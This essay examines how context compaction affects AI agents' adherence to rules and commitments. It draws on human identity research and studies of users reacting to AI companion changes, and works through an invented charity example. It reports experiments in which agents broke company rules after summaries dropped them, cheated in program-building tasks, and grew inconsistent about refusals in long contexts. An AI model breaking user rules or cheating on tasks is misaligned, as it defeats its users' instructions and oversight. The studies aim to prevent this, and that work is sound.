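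A model with the same weights can still behave very differently depending on the summary it works from. GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7 per cent of trials when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53 per cent when it worked from summaries by a DeepSeek model. In another test, GLM-5.1 broke a rule 60 per cent of the time when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. Chen designed the scenarios and deliberately made the summaries very short, so the rates may be higher than in ordinary use. But the second test is still strong evidence that omitting the rule caused the violations.

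None of these experiments tested promises. Salle and colleagues told their model to ignore any constraint that only the agent had stated, so their count would have left out a promise like "I'll check with you before I publish anything" unless the user had also asked for it. But if the conversation is the only record of a promise, compaction could lose it much as it could lose a user's instruction.

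### Long contexts without compaction

An agent's behaviour can also drift while every instruction is still in its context. Chen cites Gamage's finding that instructions not to do something become less effective as a conversation gets longer, and a study by Hadeliya and colleagues in which agents with long contexts became inconsistent about refusing requests. If that is right, a long context can weaken even dispositions that come from training. In the program-building runs, agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, when the rules were still in their context.

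Other results show less drift. The email agent deleted nothing before compaction, although its context had grown to about 100,000 tokens. GLM-5.1 also obeyed the company rule in the long-context test, but that context was only 5,900 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about sessions that last for hours. Anthropic recommends compaction partly because models focus less well in long conversations. Keeping the full context may therefore weaken a rule's influence, though summarising it may remove the rule altogether.

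Developers can avoid some of this loss by storing session norms where compaction won't change them. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, list any lasting instructions and attach the list to the summary. More than 90 per cent of the instructions then survived, and compliance rose from about 54 per cent to between 93 and 96 per cent. The test had two options, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Chen attached the company rule and the safety norms word for word after every compaction, which added about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero.

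Both methods need a rule that someone has stated. Suppose a user has cut each of the agent's last four emails to two sentences without saying why. A person working for her would soon start writing shorter emails, and an agent might too while it can still read her edits. But because she never stated a rule that the software could copy, the habit will survive compaction only if the summary happens to describe it.

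## Philosophical argument: from human judgments to a rule for compaction

An agent can pick up an unstated preference, such as the one for short emails, only from a record of events. An engineer who had read the moral-self studies might think that a summary can best do without such records. She could reason as follows:

1. People judge that someone's identity depends more on moral character than on episodic memory.
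2. People's judgments are a guide to what makes someone continue as the same person.
3. The same criterion applies to AI agents.
4. Compaction should therefore drop records of events first.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that compaction should preserve whatever makes an agent the same agent. A user might care much more about whether the agent finishes the work and keeps its promises. Even if we grant the assumption, the rest of the argument has problems.

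### A ranking of averages

Good evidence supports the claim about people's judgments. The ranking held up in experiments, and relatives' ratings of real patients were consistent with it. "Identity depends on" is too strong, because many participants seem to have been rating similarity, but the engineer could instead claim that "people think that moral change alters someone more".

A bigger problem with her argument is that a ranking of averages doesn't support a rule about every item. Dropping all event records first would make sense only if nearly every one of them mattered less than nearly every trait. In the pill study, however, traumatic memories outranked most moral traits. By those ratings, some event records should be among the last dropped.

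### Do people's judgments show what identity is?

Philosophers of personal identity have long relied on intuitions. As Strohminger (2018) points out, Locke claimed that "everyone sees" that the cobbler with the prince's consciousness is the same person as the prince. Psychologists can reasonably test such a claim, since it is about what people judge. Wagner (2022), in *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics*, thinks the moral-self studies show that "psychological continuity" is too coarse, and that philosophers need to specify which psychological features preserve identity.

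There may be a deeper reason to listen to ordinary judgments. What counts as money depends on what people accept as payment, and personal identity might be more like money than like gold, whose composition doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, Locke's use of "person" as a forensic term gives any account of personal identity moral implications. *Me, My (Moral) Self, and I* likewise notes that morality was important even in the earliest accounts of psychological continuity. If we have the concept of a person so that we can blame, trust and repay one another, the people who do these things have some authority over what "person" means.

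But people use the concept of identity for many different purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects it with survival, the anticipation of future experiences, moral responsibility and compensation, among other concerns. People's answers differ from one concern to another. They expect to feel painful injections even after losing every memory and trait, and some would save a patient who they say is not their partner. So even if identity works like money, a single rating of "the same person" can't guide all these uses.

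Wagner also warns that we can't simply infer what patients experience from what relatives perceive. He would still take the ratings seriously in decisions about advance directives, the instructions people leave for future medical care, if the ratings reflect what people want for themselves. This seems sensible, because a doctor who wants to respect a patient's wishes needs to know what the patient cares about, whatever identity turns out to be.

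In *Diachronic identity and the moral self*, Prinz and Nichols ask what kinds of continuity someone needs to count as the same person over time. Their moral-self view holds that moral continuity matters most. Their finding that people judge moral change to disrupt identity more than memory loss supports the view as an account of how people think. A defender needs an argument like the comparison with money to make it an account of what identity is.

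Anyone who uses popular judgment to defend the view that moral traits are essential to identity must also accept popular judgments that conflict with it. Wagner cites Crutchfield's suggestion that moral enhancement, such as a drug that improves someone's morals, can "kill" the person who takes it. The view makes this conclusion hard to avoid. Yet when Tobia's participants read about a cruel Phineas who became kind, they leaned clearly towards saying he was still the same man.

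Parfit's view helps the engineer even less. He thought most people are wrong about identity because they assume that "Will it be me?" must always have a yes-or-no answer, so he could not let a survey of their judgments settle the question. In his theory, losing either a memory or a trait reduces psychological connectedness, and there is no general rule that memories should be discarded first, so the engineer can get that priority only from the moral-self view.

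The ratings are therefore better evidence about how people treat one another than about what makes someone the same person over time. People who stop trusting a man because his character has changed would probably stop trusting an AI agent for the same reason. But they also stop trusting someone who keeps forgetting his promises, and we can't tell from the ratings which failure reduces trust more.

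### What users miss when an AI changes

The best evidence on whether people judge AI systems by the same criterion comes from users of AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or romance. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after the company behind Replika, a popular companion app, removed erotic role-play in February 2023. Companions that used to flirt now answered "let's change the subject".

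The researchers collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts went up by 11 percentage points, whereas it had hardly changed over the same weeks of the previous year. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that a program had classified as sad and found that 40 linked the sadness to losing the companion itself. Some users were angry as customers, since posts that mentioned refunds rose from three to 321.

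In two experiments, users of companion apps then imagined an update to their own companion. The first had 320 participants and the second 302. The table shows their average ratings out of 100:

| After the imagined update, the companion ... | Perceived identity change | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: thinks and acts as before | 23.0 | 16.2 |
| Experiment 1: is cold and rejects the user | 70.1 | 39.0 |
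| Experiment 2: thinks and acts as before | 18.4 | 13.9 |
| Experiment 2: understands language much better | 45.7 | 21.4 |
| Experiment 2: talks to over 8,000 other users and loves over 600 of them | 57.2 | 40.0 |

The figures for the first experiment come from users who could go back to the old version. When users didn't have that option, a cold companion led to more mourning (50.6). But when nothing had changed, users who could go back expected to mourn more than those who couldn't (16.2 against 8.5). De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the option made them suspect a hidden change.

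These results give the engineer some support. Users thought a companion that turned cold was no longer the same, much as participants in the human studies thought about a person who lost empathy. The wording also resembles Jim's story, since the cold companion is said to think and act as before "aside from this". But neither experiment included a companion that had lost its memories, so the results fit the claim that moral traits matter more to identity than memories do, without testing it. De Freitas and colleagues took that claim from the human studies.

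The second experiment also shows that perceived identity change is a poor measure of harm. Better language skills raised perceived change by 27 points but mourning by less than eight. Participants minded much more when the improvement meant sharing the companion's love with hundreds of others, which fits the proposal that changes matter when they damage relationships.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. This was almost the reverse of compaction, because users got new weights in a service that otherwise continued. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. One user wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not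 Rui."

Many of the complaints were about the models' manner. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users called the newer models "cold" and "robotic", but that no known earlier study had tested these claims. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a Japanese comment that the earlier model had felt warmer, like a friend.

Users also objected to how OpenAI made the change. Lai found that 27.7 per cent of posts that mentioned losing a choice also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9 per cent of other posts. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so they can't show how common these feelings were among ChatGPT's users.

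The clearest evidence about memory comes from China, where several companies restricted or withdrew user-created companions around the time new rules took effect in July 2026. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 89 posts on the social media platform RedNote and their comments and replies. Many users had copied their conversations and a description of the companion's character to another service. The companion then ran on a different model but had its old history, at least on file.

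Often this was not enough. Some new companions couldn't recall the shared past, and one referred to events that had never happened. Others used the old loving words but no longer seemed warm. Users tested whether a companion remembered earlier conversations, milestones, preferences and promises, and whether it still spoke and behaved towards them as it had before. Some were satisfied, and one felt that the companion had returned once its character, model and shared memories were back in place.

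Users object to both changed manner and lost memories. Yuan and colleagues chose posts for variety, so they can't say which complaint is more common or which loss is worse. They also describe a user of nearly three years who thought that a copy with the same memories and character would not be the same companion. That user can't have been judging by similarity alone, since a perfect copy would be just like the original.

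Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, describes a later article by De Freitas and co-workers on both the Replika update and the launch of GPT-5. The article draws on 54,861 posts and seven surveys with 1,452 participants, and reports that more users described a loss and wanted the old version back. Ru also describes a short 2013 experiment by Aylett and colleagues in which an artificial agent moved from one body to another. The agent's memory of earlier interactions affected how competent people thought it was, but was not enough to make them confident that it was the same agent.

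Researchers could test which loss matters more by giving some long-term users a companion with its old manner but no shared history, and others one with the shared history but a new manner. Ru proposes experiments of this kind and a comparison of ways to compress an agent's memory.

### From people to agents

The engineer might say that it doesn't matter whether agents are really like people. If she wants users to feel that they are still working with the same agent, then what matters is the criterion users apply when they judge whether it is the same, and users of companion apps react to a companion's coldness as people react to a friend who has changed.

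But a companion is a special case. Ru warns that we can't simply transfer the human ranking of traits to AI, and suggests that what makes an agent seem the same depends on its role. Emotional responsiveness may matter most for an intimate companion, while for an agent that someone works with, it may be the agent's goals, working style and the history of their work together. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, records of past events could matter more for a coding agent than for a romantic companion, even though coding agents depend most on compaction.

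Wagner objects to philosophers who imagine brain transplants or people who split in two, and then apply their intuitions to real people. He argues that our concept of a person developed in a world where nobody splits, so our intuitions about beings who do are not evidence about us. The same reasoning counts against applying judgments about people to software. A developer can easily divide an agent, as Parfit imagined dividing a man, by starting two agents from one summary. A developer can also restore last week's agent from a saved file.

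Some human judgments about identity may still apply to AI agents. For example, we can ask whether an agent keeps its word without deciding whether it is a person or which of two copies is the original. But the more a question depends on the agent being one particular individual, the less we can rely on human intuitions about it to decide what a summary should contain.

### A conscience without a record

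The human studies mostly concern the loss of a capacity or a lasting trait, such as Jim's conscience or an FTD patient's empathy. Compaction removes content from the context but does not change the model's weights, so the agent keeps any honesty or carefulness it acquired in training.

This suggests a good defence of the engineer's conclusion. If character is safe in the weights, and developers can resend their standing instructions after every compaction, then compaction can lose only the events of the session, many of which are worthless.

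But moral conduct also depends on remembering events. Jim's bank loan is an example. If he has lost his conscience, he may know about the debt but not care. If he has kept his conscience but lost his memories, he would gladly repay the loan but doesn't know he owes it. The bank doesn't get its money in either case. Nobody would call the forgetful Jim dishonest, and readers might well agree that he is "still Jim", but that rating doesn't show whether he can meet his obligations.

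Compaction puts an agent in roughly the position of the forgetful Jim. To keep a promise, an agent needs both a disposition to keep promises, which is in the weights, and some record that it made one, which may exist only in the conversation. The same goes for obeying a prohibition. The engineer divides an agent into character to keep and events to drop, but a commitment made during a session involves both. Her rule would protect the disposition, which compaction doesn't change, and drop the record that the agent needs to act on it.

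### An invented example

Marta runs a small charity, and an agent is rebuilding its donation website. On Tuesday, the agent imported the donor list twice, so 212 people received a second receipt by email. It admitted the mistake. Marta told it not to email donors until she had approved the message, and the agent promised that before the new site opened, it would give her a list of every donor record it had changed. She also mentioned that her father was dying and that she might be slow to reply, and she asked the agent to stop using bullet points. The rest of the session is a long log of attempts to fix the payment form, which still doesn't work.

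The context holds 100,000 tokens and the agent must cut it to 10,000. In the table, 1 marks the item most worth keeping by each standard, and an equals sign marks a tie:

| Item | Tokens now | Human ratings | Parfitian connectedness | Task success | Duties to Marta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition: no emails to donors without approval | 500 | 1= | 6 | 3= | 1 |
| Promise: a list of changed records | 1,500 | 1= | 4 | 3= | 2 |
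| Admitted mistake: the second receipts | 12,000 | 3= | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Personal disclosure: Marta's father | 5,000 | 3= | 3 | 3= | 4 |
| Style preference: no bullet points | 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 3= | 5 |
| Debugging log | 80,000 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Nobody has asked people to rate items like these, so the order in the column for human ratings comes from the pill study. The prohibition and the promise count as moral traits (loyalty and honesty), the mistake and the disclosure as cherished memories, the style preference as a preference, and the log as something like memories of commuting. This applies the ratings generously, because the agent would be just as honest and loyal without any of these records. Strictly, the high scores for moral traits don't apply to them at all.

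For connectedness, the table simply counts direct links between the agent before and after compaction, and assumes that a longer record provides more of them. The log comes first only because most of the session went into it. Parfit also allowed for stronger and weaker links, and a promise looks like a strong one. With enough weight on strength, the promise would come first. His theory doesn't supply those weights, so it can't settle the order by itself. (It is also debatable whether reading about an event in a summary is the kind of direct link that Parfit had in mind.)

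Task success here means that the new site works. The log matters most because it records which repairs have already failed, although the agent could rediscover some of that from its files. The mistake comes second because the same fault could spoil another import. The other four items don't affect whether the site works. For example, the payment form would still work if the agent emailed every donor against Marta's wishes.

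The last column ranks what the agent, or the company that runs it, owes Marta. The prohibition comes first because another unwanted email would reach hundreds of people and nobody could take it back. The promise comes next, since only Marta can release the agent from it. She also needs to know about the mistake, in case a donor asks why he received two receipts.

The mistake shows why settling questions of identity wouldn't settle what to keep in a summary. In *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*, Khoury and Matheson argue that someone can become less blameworthy for a past action over time, and that being the same person isn't enough to remain blameworthy. If they are right, whoever is to blame for the second receipts may eventually deserve less blame, even if the agent is still the same agent. But the donors are still owed an explanation, and leaving the mistake out of a summary doesn't give them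 one.

The disclosure is the hardest item to place, because Marta may want the agent to be patient without wanting it to keep a record of her father's illness. Ru would let users decide which personal information a system retains, and prefers an abstract version to the raw record where the abstract version is enough. The summary could note that Marta may be slow to reply this week without giving the reason. Ru also points out that if a companion's summary keeps only "the user likes to be comforted", it loses the history of how the two of them found a way of comforting that worked. A companion's user might mind that loss very much, but Marta probably values discretion more.

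The rankings differ most on the log and the prohibition. The log ranks first for connectedness and task success but last by human ratings and duties, which both put the prohibition first. The prohibition ranks last for connectedness. An agent that keeps only what helps it finish the task could therefore discard the instruction that matters most to Marta.

The engineer's rule does worse than any of the four rankings. If she counts the style preference as part of the agent's character and the promise as something that happened on Tuesday, she will keep the preference and drop the promise. None of the rankings puts the preference above the promise, including the human ratings she started from.

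The agent doesn't have to make that choice. It can state each of the five shorter items in a sentence or two, using perhaps 250 tokens in total, and still have about 9,750 for the most useful parts of the log. It can drop most of the 12,000 tokens about the mistake, because they consist of diagnosis, apologies and repairs that are now complete.

The summary should still include the reason for the prohibition, because it helps the agent judge how far the commitment extends. Suppose the agent later considers texting donors. "Don't email donors without approval" doesn't cover texts, but if the summary adds "because 212 donors received a second receipt", the agent could work out that Marta would object to them too. Recording the event takes only a few words.

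This suggests that the agent should judge each event by whether a commitment, an unfinished repair or someone's understanding of what happened still depends on it, rather than by whether it belongs to memory or character. The agent can't always tell in advance which events will matter later. For example, the log might record that one donor has two accounts. That has nothing to do with the payment form, but a month later Marta might ask whether anyone was charged twice. Saving the whole conversation outside the context would protect against such cases if the agent thinks to look there.
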